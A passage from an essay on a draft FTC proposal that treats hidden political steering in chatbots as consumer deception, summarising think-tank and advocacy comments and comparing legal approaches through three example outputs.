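Much of the draft reads as if the FTC meant to punish left-wing answers. But Moriarty observes that the draft's legal argument applies to claims companies make about their models, not to statements the models make. A company could build a chatbot with a strong political slant, as long as it didn't lead users to expect a neutral one. On this reading, the FTC would only have to compare what a company promised with what it built, without deciding which political views are correct.

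Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) reject that distinction in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a comment from a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. They argue that nobody can police a promise of accuracy without deciding what is accurate. In 2004 activists asked the FTC to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced", but the FTC's chairman declined because the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself. Encyclopedias have also promised impartiality for a century without the FTC checking their articles.

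Who is right depends on what the company promised. If a company advertises a chatbot as having no political instructions, but its internal records show that engineers told it to favour one party, the FTC could prove deception from the records without judging the chatbot's answers. If the company promised only "accurate answers", the agency would have to find inaccurate ones, which would put it in the position that TechFreedom describes. Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to claims that investigators can verify, such as a claim that a system consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to avoid.

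The draft goes well beyond such claims by treating general marketing as an implied promise about design. Its examples include the slogan "Meet your thinking partner" and a description of Grok as "truth-seeking". Sayyed considers many of these puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary buyers don't take literally. The evidence about what consumers expect is also thin. The draft claims that consumers accept outputs unchecked more than 90% of the time, based on Anthropic's finding that users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations. Szóka and colleagues reply that the users may simply have been busy. Sayyed notes that people can also rely on a chatbot while expecting it to balance accuracy with safety and tact.

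### Supporters and critics

Supporters reasonably argue that consumers can't protect themselves from steering they don't know about. Sayyed, who wants large parts of the draft rewritten, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions should know if it pursues objectives they wouldn't expect. Szóka and colleagues think competition is enough, because users can put the same question to several chatbots and compare the answers. Comparison would expose an obvious slant in one chatbot, but it would not help much if several companies shared the slant, or if the steering affected only a few answers on subjects the user knew little about.

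The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank focused on national security, wants the FTC to go further. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) asks for labels on answers that rely heavily on the state media of adversaries such as China, Russia and Iran. FDD points out that such a label would not require anyone to decide whether the information was true. Labeling would be practical when a chatbot has just fetched a page from a known Russian site. Labeling influence that comes from training would be much harder, because state-scripted text often reaches a corpus through sites with no visible link to the state, as Waight and colleagues found.

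Many critics focus on the power the theory would give the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. TechFreedom, a free-market group, reaches a similar conclusion. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 social media case in which the Supreme Court held that it is not the government's job to correct what it sees as bias in private speech. The court did not decide whether the choices that shape a model's answers have the same protection. The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

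Sayyed adds that the draft applies its principle selectively. Its examples of hidden objectives are mostly progressive, such as equity, while a footnote exempts certain refusals and cybersecurity limits. But a user whose request triggers an undisclosed safety rule also gets something other than what they asked for. The exemptions may be sensible, but the law of deception provides no basis for requiring notice of one kind of undisclosed objective and not the other. After an election, the agency could also change which objectives it counts as ideological.

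The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, disputes the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says that idea contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems. The center is right about false stereotypes, since correcting them improves accuracy, but some measures of fairness do conflict with accurate prediction.

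### Three outputs

The approaches differ most clearly when applied to particular outputs. Suppose one chatbot tells an adult that 8 grams of paracetamol a day is safe, when the usual maximum is 4. Another states as fact that the atomic bombing of Hiroshima was necessary to end the Second World War. A hiring program adds points to some applicants' scores to narrow a gap between men and women. The table shows which of these outputs each approach would probably cover.

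| Approach | Wrong dose | Historical judgement | Adjusted score | Must an official decide what is true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty against careless speech | Yes | Yes, if one-sided | Only if it poses as a factual answer | Yes, and which views deserve space |
| Standard against negligent falsehood | Yes, if the system could have known | Only for clear factual errors | Only if it misstates what it measures | Yes |
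| European accuracy principle | No, unless it concerns a patient's data | No | Yes, for wrong facts about an applicant | Yes, about one person |
| US defamation law | No | No | Rarely | Yes, about one person |
| FTC proposal | Only with hidden steering or false advertising | Only with hidden steering or false advertising | Yes, if undisclosed | Only if the company promised accuracy |
| Colorado's laws | No | No | Yes, if it discriminates | No, but someone must decide what counts as discrimination |

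The wrong dose is the strongest case for a duty of truth, because medicines regulators already approve dosing instructions and a court could rely on that existing official finding. The FTC proposal does little here, because an accidental error is not steering. A company that advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice would face more legal risk. Even then, American law distinguishes between advertising and content. Szóka and colleagues describe a 2020 case in which the FTC sued the sellers of a book about diabetes. The court would not assess the book's medical theories in general, but it found two false claims in the advertising, including one that the method had nothing to do with diet.

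The historical judgement is the worst case, because historians disagree about what Japan's leaders would have done without the bomb, and no regulator can settle that. The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose would require the chatbot to represent the main schools of thought, without requiring an official answer. Somebody would have to decide which schools count, and a government with strong views about the war could use that power to promote them. The FTC could act without an official history only if it had evidence of a hidden instruction. Inferring the instruction from the answer alone would require it to judge the history.

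Whether the hiring score can be true or false depends on what it is meant to do. Suppose it is meant to predict how well people will do the job, but the program learned from managers who rated women 5 points lower than men for the same work. Adding 5 points to women's scores would make the predictions more accurate, though it would make them less accurate if the managers had rated everyone fairly. If the score is only a recommendation about whom to interview, it is neither true nor false.

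Colorado's approach doesn't depend on settling this, because it concerns whether the system discriminates. A simple duty to disclose doesn't depend on it either, since the developer would only have to tell employers that it had adjusted the scores, and why. An official would not have to work out whether the managers were fair unless the developer also claimed that the adjustment had made the scores more accurate.
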